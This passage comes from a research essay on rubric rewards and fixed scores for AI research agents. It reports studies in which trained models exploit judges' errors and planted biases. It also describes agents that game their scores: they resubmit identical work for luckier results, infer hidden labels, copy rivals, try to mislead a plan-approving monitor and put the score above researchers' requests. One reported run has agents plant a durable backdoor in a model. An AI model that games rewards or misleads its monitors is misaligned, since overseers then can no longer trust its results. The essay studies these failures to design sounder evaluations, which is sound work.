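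Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, but a judge's accuracy on the original model's answers is a poor guide to its accuracy later on. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns credit, including answers that its judge credits by mistake. Scores on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, confirmed that quality suffered. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. With larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the weak judge's exploitation rate still climbed by about 25 percentage points.

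Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 false credits into three types of error:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A judge of alignment papers might credit "tests three model families" when a paper tests two.
- In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. A paper might describe its control group without explaining why the control is adequate, and get credit for the explanation.
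- In 29%, the answer made a related claim or was merely on the right topic. A paper that discusses rare failures might get credit for estimating how often they happen.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. *MetaRubric* (2026), which also adapts its rubrics during training, describes a similar problem in which a generic statement earns the credit meant for a specific one. Training may then reinforce vague answers, because they can score as well as answers that do what the criterion asks.

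One warning sign can be measured without the panel. The researchers put the rubric in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the model would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Under the weak judge, the training reward gave no such warning, because it was still at or near its maximum when training ended.

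The panel can be wrong. On a separate set of answers, its unanimous rejections matched medical and scientific experts' verdicts about as well as experts usually match each other. The researchers also trained each combination of judge and field only once, so small differences between runs may be due to chance. The gap between the weak and strong judges is probably too large to be due to chance.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

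A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness. It lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness, and its overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Using the strong judge instead of the weak one cut the fall in overall quality by more than half in both fields.

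Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the criteria is the problem. They classified nearly 13,000 of them and found that presence criteria, which specify what an answer should include, held 90.2% of the weight, while absence criteria, which specify what it should avoid, held 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% by weight, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Their explanation is that a rubric's author can list the facts and disclaimers a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might be bloated, tangential or subtly false.

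Their data also suggest that the model made more mistakes mainly because it wrote more. As it met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answers contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed.

The researchers did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated. On HealthBench questions, where absence criteria hold 22.5% of the weight, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. But the model answering those questions had been trained on the original, presence-heavy rubrics, so the smaller fall is little evidence of what a better balanced reward would do.

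*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and found an even sharper reversal, which it attributes to the addition. The model's score for covering rubric items rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria, which were not used in training, test whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient. Told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

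The researchers then kept the wording of every training criterion and changed only how the verdicts were combined, giving credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them. This raised the physicians' score to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% left the score at 27.1, so length alone was not the main problem. The incentive was visible even before training. Adding the name of a relevant item to an untrained model's answer, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9.

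The two explanations are compatible. Adding up scores rewards easy extras, and without criteria for what to leave out, those extras carry no penalty. Regrouping recovered only a third of the loss, so missing criteria could explain much of the other two-thirds.

Training on a rubric doesn't always do this kind of damage. When the researchers used the same method in four fields, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. They don't know why it rose in writing.

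Judges without a rubric don't always measure quality reliably either. When two judge models compared scientific answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's answers in about 1% of pairs and the other in about 90%. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model's answers, as did every member of Mahmoud's panel. The evidence that quality fell is therefore much stronger for medicine than for science.

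### Training a model to plan research

The experiment closest to rewarding research had a more encouraging result. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. They used other language models to extract a research goal from each of about 6,900 machine-learning papers, along with ten criteria that a good plan for that goal should meet. A frozen copy of the original model, Qwen-3-30B, judged the plans against these criteria, which the model in training could not see.

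A plan earned credit for a criterion only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and using money and effort efficiently. Plans kept getting longer in early experiments, so the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words.

They then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts for each goal.

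| What the experts compared | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that rubric rewards can improve work nobody can check automatically, because the judge was no stronger than the model being trained and the experts had no part in the training. The experts also rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. A jury of stronger models judged that a version trained on medical goals also wrote better plans for machine-learning goals, so the model had probably learned something general about planning.

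The average rating rose only modestly, though, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, and nobody carried out the plans to see whether they worked. The trained model's plans were also more complicated, which is probably why the experts found them less feasible and somewhat less clear.

The feasibility result is particularly relevant to anyone negotiating a rubric, because the guidelines covered cost and effort. The training judge rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used in training, rated them as decreasingly efficient. The rubric failed to protect efficiency because the training judge was bad at recognising it.

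The two judges' overall scores also diverged after about step 120, when the training judge's score kept rising but Claude's stopped rising with it. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the training judge's scores. The researchers used this comparison to choose the version from step 100 for their main results. The experts' 70% therefore describes a model from before the divergence, and there is no comparable expert evaluation of the later plans.

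Stronger models detected the divergence, but a jury of three such models agreed only weakly with the experts on individual pairs of plans ($\kappa$ = 0.297). That level of agreement may be enough to reveal a trend across hundreds of plans, but it makes step 120 a rough estimate of when the problem began.

*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) found that a model could infer 31% of the criteria in Goel's machine-learning dataset from the research goal alone. A plan could therefore earn some credit on these criteria by rewording the goal. Some of them are still useful, because a plan should respect the constraints in its goal, but a judge has to check that the plan satisfies each constraint and doesn't just mention it.

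### Why quality rises and then falls

Researchers had measured this pattern before rubrics became a common reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a set-up like that of Coste's later study of ensembles, but with a single small reward model trained to imitate a large one. As optimization against the small model continued, its score kept rising, while the large model's score, which was treated as the true one, rose at first and later fell.

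When the system picked the best of many outputs, a simple formula described the change in true score:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the formula is $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, which falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

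Larger reward models and more training data led to higher true scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) makes the position of the peak depend explicitly on the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. A fixed rubric has no such number to increase, so the main options are a better judge and criteria that separate good work from excellent work.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the top of the scale matters so much. In theory, training with a penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor for an output with a reward of 1 is about 22,000 times the factor for an output with a reward of 0. The model soon stops producing low-scoring work,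 so mistakes in ranking that work stop mattering.

Suppose a model's answers to some question are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in true quality. A rubric ranks them all correctly except that it places the worst 5% above everything else, perhaps because they imitate the look of excellent answers. Zhang and colleagues' formula then gives these averages:

| Strength of optimisation ($1/\beta$) | Rubric score | True quality |
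|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The rubric ranks nearly every pair of answers correctly, and moderate optimisation improves the answers. Beyond that, the model increasingly writes the few bad answers that the rubric ranks highest. If the rubric instead ranked the whole bottom half in reverse order and the top half correctly, true quality at an optimisation strength of 10 would be 0.898, compared with 0.900 for a perfect ranking.

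Real rubrics seem to work worst on stronger answers, where, according to the theory, they most need to be accurate. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone and compared the resulting scores with GPT-4.1's own preferences between answers. The scores and preferences agreed on 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. The researchers counted ties as disagreements, so the lower figure probably reflects many pairs that the rubrics scored equally.

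They then showed GPT-4.1 pairs of excellent answers and asked it to turn the differences into new criteria. With four varied pairs for each prompt, agreement on the stronger answers rose to 47.9%. In medicine, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% with the original rubrics to 34.4% with the refined ones. Models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while the refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training. The refinement was finished before training began, so it would be compatible with precommitment. But GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, and another judge might have found a smaller improvement.

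### Planting a known bias in the judge

When one judge's score rises and a stronger judge's falls, something has gone wrong, because a fixed bias in either judge could not produce that divergence (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026). It is harder to tell what the model has learned to exploit, because real judges have many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of each answer.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a bias to the reward. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has some irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The model is trained on the total, but the researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when it begins to optimize for the bonus at the expense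 of the task.

They trained Qwen3-4B on two kinds of task with four different biases, making eight combinations. Reward hacking appeared in six.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Association with success, early on | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical conversations | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical conversations | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
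| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The association is an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that did well on the task itself. Within each kind of task, the model found a bias sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers, probably because training was already reinforcing the feature along with the good work. The evidence comes from only six runs of one small model, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

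The same thing could happen with research papers. If a judge overrates both long lists of experiments and boasting, an agent might learn to exploit the first sooner, because good papers often do contain many experiments. For the same reason, a reviewer would find the problem harder to notice.

In two of the runs, nothing appeared to be wrong for more than 450 steps, so a short pilot would have missed the problem with the judge. Once hacking began, the damage could be serious. Training with the self-praise bonus left the model's HealthBench score at 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8. The same training without a bonus raised it to 47.4, which also supports using rubric rewards when the judge is sound.

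An AI agent that read the training logs, without seeing which part of the reward came from the bonus, could usually tell when hacking had started. The best version placed the start within the researchers' range in four runs and missed it by five or six steps in the other two. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs. Real judges would be a harder test, since each of these runs had only one planted bias.

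### What carries over to a joint rubric

The findings about judges probably carry over most directly to negotiated criteria, because a model would still have to decide whether a paper meets each one, and the errors that Mahmoud's team found were similar in two fields and with two quite different judges. Negotiation could make one of these errors more common. About a third of false credits, the largest group, came from judges that checked one of two demands joined by "and" and overlooked the other, and rivals often settle an argument by joining their demands this way. Splitting these criteria would help the judge, but it would also let an agent earn credit for meeting only the easier demand.

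The rubrics were specific to each prompt, whereas a joint rubric would apply the same criteria to many papers. Shan and Shao point out that using fixed general principles assumes they transfer from one task to another. In Mahmoud's medical rubrics, nearly half the weight was on specific facts that the answer should state. Rival schools couldn't write criteria like that, because nobody knows in advance what the research will find.

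Rival schools would have to rely on more general criteria, which may be easier to satisfy superficially. During Mahmoud's medical run, the share of safety disclaimers the model included rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, while the share of specific facts rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. A criterion such as "States a limitation" is much closer to a disclaimer than to a medical fact.

Goel's team also trained a smaller model with only the general guidelines. It met 20.9% of the goal-specific criteria, up from 12.0% before training, compared with 29.7% for a model trained on both the guidelines and the goal-specific criteria. The comparison favours the model trained on goal-specific criteria, but it suggests that general criteria can teach something useful and still leave a good deal out.

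An agent trained repeatedly on the same list would have thousands of chances to learn exactly what satisfies each criterion. But the schools could examine seven or even fifty criteria closely and test the judge on difficult examples of each, which nobody could do by hand for the thousands of criteria in Mahmoud's data. Zhang's method of refining a rubric with pairs of excellent answers would be harder to apply here, because the schools would need to agree on which of two excellent papers is better, and this is where they are most likely to disagree.

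The small scale of the experiments is another reason for caution. The trained models had at most 32 billion parameters and produced answers or plans, not finished studies. A more capable agent might do more real work to earn its reward, but it might also find more of the judge's mistakes. Gao's team found that a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one against the same reward model, but both are small by current standards.

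Finally, language models wrote most of the training rubrics in these experiments, and no rival could object to them. Rivals might write more absence criteria to guard against each other's shortcuts, but they would have to do so deliberately. In the invented rubric for the paper on lying, only one of the seven criteria is an absence criterion. Presence criteria account for 14 of the 16 points, or 87.5%, so the rubric is almost as lopsided as those that made the medical answers worse.

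## What have AI research agents done when given a fixed score?

The models in the previous section wrote short answers or plans, and training changed their weights in response to the scores. Researchers have also let AI agents carry out whole alignment projects against a fixed score. In the three sets of runs described here, the agents searched against the score, but nobody trained them on it, so their own weights stayed the same. (Their experiments often involved training some smaller model, but that model was the thing under study.)

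Any gaming in these runs therefore came from tendencies the agents already had, and training them on the same scores could strengthen those tendencies. A search also keeps only its best result, so one lucky or dishonest attempt can decide the outcome even if all the others were honest.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported a very large gain on a small-scale imitation of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, and some of the labels are wrong. The researcher must find a way to use these labels that makes the strong model better than the weak one. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

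The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student taught by weak model} - \text{weak model}}{\text{student taught with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong one would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% using only the weak model's labels has a PGR of 0.75.

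Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings and code with each other. One of the simple ideas, which scored 0.68, was to train the strong model first on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, then on all of them. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", with a single objective measure of success.

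The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents never saw the correct labels for the test data, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score each time. They could therefore keep whichever method happened to suit that particular data, so the test was not strictly held out.

The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. Some relied on accidental patterns in the data, such as the most common answer to a maths problem usually being correct. Others tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, inferred hidden labels from changes in the score, or, when asked to predict whether code worked, ran it to find out. Wen and colleagues had put a lot of effort into preventing shortcuts, for example by balancing right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty, but they write that none of them predicted the ones the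 agents found.

Patching the environment did not solve the problem, because the agents found new shortcuts that the researchers hadn't expected either. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extreme, around ten over hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and gamed the score in the same ways. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar pattern across many other tests. Making a test harder to exploit usually reduces gaming, but more capable models have more ways around the obstacles.

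Testing on harder questions, or on questions from a different source, did not always expose the shortcuts either. On the maths and coding tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on these tests, presumably because the new questions contained the same patterns.

The team excluded the gamed entries it detected. It tried two of the best methods from the chat task on the maths and coding tasks, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on maths and made coding performance worse. Because the agents had developed both methods on the chat data, the maths and coding results are better evidence of real progress than the 0.97.

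In a trial at production scale, the team adapted one method to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems. The result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method was apparently never tested at this scale. They suspect that they measured the larger model's own preferences too crudely for the method to work. This one trial is weak evidence that none of the methods would transfer, but it leaves open whether a near-perfect score on two small models is useful for training a large one.

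### Several measures for each of ten failures

Two members of that team later helped build a much more robust score for the study described in the first section, in which five agents share a leaderboard and propose training methods for a small model. The latest version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), reports results for ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). The new title describes the work more fairly than an earlier one, which included the word "Reliably", because all ten faults already had public benchmarks.

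Because the score was a geometric mean over several benchmarks, a method had to improve all of them to score above zero. To test how much this mattered, the researchers ran one team of agents on prompt injection with a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect result on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2.0% of the gap and widened it by 11.9%, respectively. The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), using three teams with one benchmark each. Every team improved its result on its own benchmark, but the average change on the other benchmarks was close to zero.

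Before training the small model, an agent also had to write a short paper, without results, explaining its method and the reasons for it. The system froze this description and attached it to the score, so the agent could not invent a better rationale afterwards. One monitor, another Claude model, checked the code for forbidden data, and a second monitor rejected any method whose code differed materially from its description. This procedure precommits the agent to its method but does not bind the researchers to their criteria.

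Finally, each fault had a true held-out test. The agents knew that one existed, but the operating system blocked them from reading its data. The researchers then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model improvises conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10.

The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten faults. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and tests with Petri showed less of the bad behaviour in nearly every comparison. For seven faults, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for each one. That comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and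 the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a well-built fixed score can lead agents to do useful alignment research. The agents raised the scores they could see, and the improvement also appeared in tests they could not optimize against.

The gains did not keep growing all the way up the leaderboard, however. For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking:

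| Method | Deception, audit score (lower is safer) | Prompt injection, audit score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement had come by the middle. The difference between the middle and the top is small for prompt injection and within the margin of error for deception. Four methods for each of two faults are too few to show whether progress stops there, but it is encouraging that this looks more like a plateau than the clear fall in quality that rubric training caused in medicine.

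#### Cheating, and a check that was too lenient

A monitor read the agents' logs after each run, and the researchers counted 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) as attempts to cheat. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method so that random variation might raise its score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans (some attempts fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the researchers reported.

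The real number may be higher, since a monitor can miss cases. The researchers also say their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

The capability check, meant to stop an agent from fixing a fault by making the model worse at everything else, was a weaker safeguard. The researchers tested each trained model on general knowledge, school maths and following precise instructions, and they disqualified a method if its 95% confidence interval on any test was entirely below the untrained model's. With only 200 or 300 questions per test, the intervals were wide. If a model gets 75% of 200 questions right, its interval extends about six points in each direction, so two models' intervals can overlap when their scores are almost 12 points apart.

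The check still let sizeable drops through. General knowledge mostly held up, but the ability to follow precise instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and with five of them it fell by between 9.5 and 12.0 points. The method for reducing reward hacking also lowered maths scores by 10.0 points. Chen and colleagues report all this and say that the check only rules out a collapse. Halving the smallest drop it can detect would take four times as many questions.

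Rival schools could easily make the same mistake. How strict "does not damage general abilities" is depends on the number of test questions and on whether harm or its absence must be proved, but both schools would probably accept the criterion at once because it sounds strict. It rejects a method only when there is strong evidence of harm, which a small test is less likely to provide, so a small test makes the criterion easier to pass.

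Another check worked much better. In a separate set of runs, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a larger model, GLM-4-32B, with Petri's ratings as the score. The researchers expected that the easiest way to look safe would be to refuse more requests, so they disqualified any version that refused harmless requests noticeably more often than the original model. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but failed this check, and the best one that passed scored 21.6. The checks rejected 73 submissions, 69 of which refused too many harmless requests.

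The check worked because the researchers had anticipated excessive refusal and because no other result could make up for failing it. If excessive refusal had been one weighted criterion among several, the 48.0 submission might still have won by scoring so well on the others.

They also tried using a model judge to enforce something closer to research taste. Without it, the agents rarely strayed far from the published literature, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. In two extra runs, the judge approved only proposals it rated surprising enough. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In Petri's audits, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse than the old one and barely better than the untrained model. Two runs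 are too few to settle much, but a judge's approval of an idea may have little to do with whether it works.

In a final experiment with a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more promising than the earlier null result, but the agent was optimising the same audit score that the researchers report, so this result lacks the separate test that makes the main results convincing.

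### When a model judge reads the work

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026), from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes three runs whose results differed greatly by task. In each run, a small team of Claude agents submitted work to a shared leaderboard.

In the worst run, which was also the most open-ended, the agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers had been absorbing their opinions from Claude. Model judges scored the post on several qualities. Over about 150 submissions, the text barely changed, and most of the changes were to wording or sentence order. The agents had found that the judges were inconsistent (the same content scored 5.75 once and 3.0 another time), so they kept resubmitting identical text to try to get a higher score.

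An agent can raise its best score by resubmitting the same draft, which takes almost no effort. Suppose the scores for an unchanged draft follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the leaderboard keeps the best. The best of 20 submissions will be about 1.9 points above the draft's average, and the best of 150 about 2.6 points above it. Improving the draft by half a point might take hours of research, and submitting the better draft 20 times would lead to about the same best score as submitting the old one 70 times.

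The researchers intervened three times. When they asked the agents to try new things, the agents made slightly bigger edits and then resubmitted more. When they changed the weights in the score, the agents studied the new judge, concluded that it was noisy too and went back to resubmitting. The researchers also supplied a draft one of them had written, but the agents dropped it when it scored poorly. The agents followed their original instructions to maximise the score over the later requests to do better research.

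The same thing happened in a rerun with a different Claude model and no interventions. One agent that restarted with an empty memory did begin collecting data from an online forum for alignment research, but it went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place on the leaderboard.

Arcadia Impact cautions that the agents in this run may have inferred that misrepresenting the results was acceptable, because its researchers had fixed the post's conclusion in advance and told the agents to argue for only one side. A joint rubric would fix the criteria but leave the conclusion open, so it might encourage less gaming than this task did.

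#### The run with nothing left to optimise

In the most successful run, the agents had to plant a backdoor in a model, meaning a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. The backdoor had to survive further training without harming the model's abilities. The agents reached the maximum official score almost immediately, so they designed harder tests of their own, improved their methods against those tests and found a way to make the backdoor last. The researchers judged the result correct and useful. When they repeated the run with one fewer agent, the agents again noticed that the score was no longer informative and built harder tests.

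Arcadia Impact suggests that the agents could pursue the purpose of the task because they could no longer pursue the score. This is plausible, but the backdoor and blog post tasks also differed in how easily an agent could build a better test, which may matter just as much. An agent can check whether a backdoor has survived by retraining the model and trying the trigger, without asking anyone's opinion. It is much harder to build a test of whether a blog post makes a good argument.

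Agents working without human direction don't always build hard tests. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked an agent to create benchmarks that would challenge other research agents. Without direction, it produced one on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100. When a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material, Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9 on one benchmark and 84.4 on another. When the agent got only one sentence of direction for the same two benchmarks, the scores were 83.1 and 90.7. The undirected result comes from one run, but it suggests that Arcadia's agents benefited from a goal that people had already made quite specific.

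Arcadia's remaining run shows how easily people can miss gaming when a score is rising. The agents were teaching a model a set of invented associations and were scored on the model's accuracy on data they could not see. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had done valuable work. The team then copied each agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what its goal was. One agent had submitted more than ten nearly identical versions to exploit random variation, and another had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. This did not ruin the run, but the team could not have detected it from the score alone.

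### What separated the good runs from the bad

| Runs | What the score depended on | Test with no feedback to the agents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Predictions, compared with hidden labels | Maths and coding data, for methods found on chat data | Large gain, partial transfer, varied gaming |
| Chen and colleagues | A trained model's behaviour on several benchmarks | A held-out benchmark and, in the main runs, Petri | Gains on all ten faults, little detected cheating |
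| Arcadia, invented associations | A trained model's accuracy | None described | Steady gains, some gaming |
| Arcadia, backdoors | Whether the backdoor survived retraining | None described | A useful result, after the score stopped rising |
| Arcadia, blog post | Model judges' opinion of the text | None described | Almost no change in the text |

The clearest difference is that every run with real progress was scored on something an experiment had produced, such as a trained model's behaviour. Some of Chen's benchmarks used model judges, but those judges assessed what the trained model did, so an agent couldn't raise its score by describing its method more persuasively. In the blog post run, the judges saw only the text. Most criteria in a joint rubric would also be about a paper's text, which is a good reason to expect more gaming than Chen's team found.

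Resubmitting in the hope of a luckier score was also much more worthwhile in some runs than in others. Chen's agents had to train a model for about 30 minutes to get another score, and real improvements could usually beat a lucky repeat. The blog post could be rescored with little effort, and chance changed its score more than most edits did. Before they start, schools could have the judge score the same few papers many times to measure how much its scores vary by chance.

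A separate test without feedback also matters, though more for checking whether a run has worked than for making it work. Wen's agents gamed their score in several ways, but the researchers could still learn something by trying the best methods on other data. Without such a test, they would have had to rely on the score of 0.97.

These comparisons are rough, because the tasks, models and safeguards all varied. The jailbreak experiment by Chen and colleagues is better controlled, because its three teams differed only in the benchmark that set their score. But none of the three studies took a single problem and tried both a score based on an experiment's results and one based on a judge's reading of the text, although this comparison would take fairly few resources.

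All three sets of runs are some way from a joint rubric. Wen's single number is the furthest, because there was nothing to negotiate about what counted as a correct label. Chen's score is closer in form, because it combined several criteria that the team had fixed beforehand and included checks that a high score could not override. But rival schools hadn't negotiated it, and it measured only what behavioural researchers usually measure. Its benchmarks averaged about 200 examples each, so a mathematical researcher would learn very little from them about rare failures. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria.

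The blog post run scored work in the way most similar to a joint rubric, and it went badly. A joint rubric could improve on it, for instance by replacing broad ratings with yes-or-no questions that a judge would answer more consistently. It would also apply to many different papers, so an agent could not keep submitting one text. But an agent could still learn which phrases satisfied the judge.

It is also unclear whether agents can yet do the open-ended work that such a rubric would be meant to encourage. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample,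 and newer agents may already do better. But an agent that is good at engineering and weak at open-ended research would earn points much more reliably from criteria about controls and released code than from a criterion that asks for a result of lasting importance.

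## How can research satisfy every criterion and still tell neither school anything?

The agents that kept resubmitting one blog post were easy to catch once somebody read the submissions. But a paper can also meet every criterion honestly, with real controls and released code, and report a result that both schools already expected. To spot such papers, the schools need a way to measure how much they learn from a result.

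### Measuring what an experiment teaches

In 1956 the statistician Lindley proposed a measure, now called expected information gain, for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the fall in uncertainty that a researcher should expect from running an experiment. To calculate it, she starts with how likely each hypothesis seems, works out how much each possible result would reduce her uncertainty, and averages those reductions, weighted by the probability of each result.

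With two rival views at even odds and an experiment that comes out either positive or negative, the formula is

$$\text{EIG} = h\!\left(\frac{p_A + p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{h(p_A) + h(p_B)}{2}, \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability of a positive result if school A is right, $p_B$ is the same for school B, and $h$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The answer is in bits, and an experiment certain to settle the question would yield one bit.

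Suppose the behavioural and mathematical schools disagree about whether training a model to be honest in ordinary conversations also makes it honest in rare, high-stakes ones. In experiment 1, an agent trains a model on ordinary conversations and then searches hard for rare failures. The behavioural school gives a probability of 0.9 that the training made these failures less common, and the mathematical school gives 0.2. In experiment 2, the agent trains the same model and tests it on more ordinary conversations. Both schools expect the training to work there, with the behavioural school giving a probability of 0.95 and the mathematical school 0.90.

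The rubric has five equally weighted criteria. Four concern method, and both experiments are certain to meet them. The fifth requires a clear positive result.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result, at even odds between the schools | 0.55 | 0.925 |
| Belief in the behavioural view after a positive result | 82% | 51% |
| Belief in the behavioural view after a negative result | 11% | 33% |
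| Expected information gain | 0.40 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Expected score on all five criteria | 0.91 | 0.985 |
| Score on the four method criteria alone | 1 | 1 |

An agent rewarded on all five criteria should choose experiment 2, even though one run of experiment 1 would provide more information than 60 independent runs of experiment 2.

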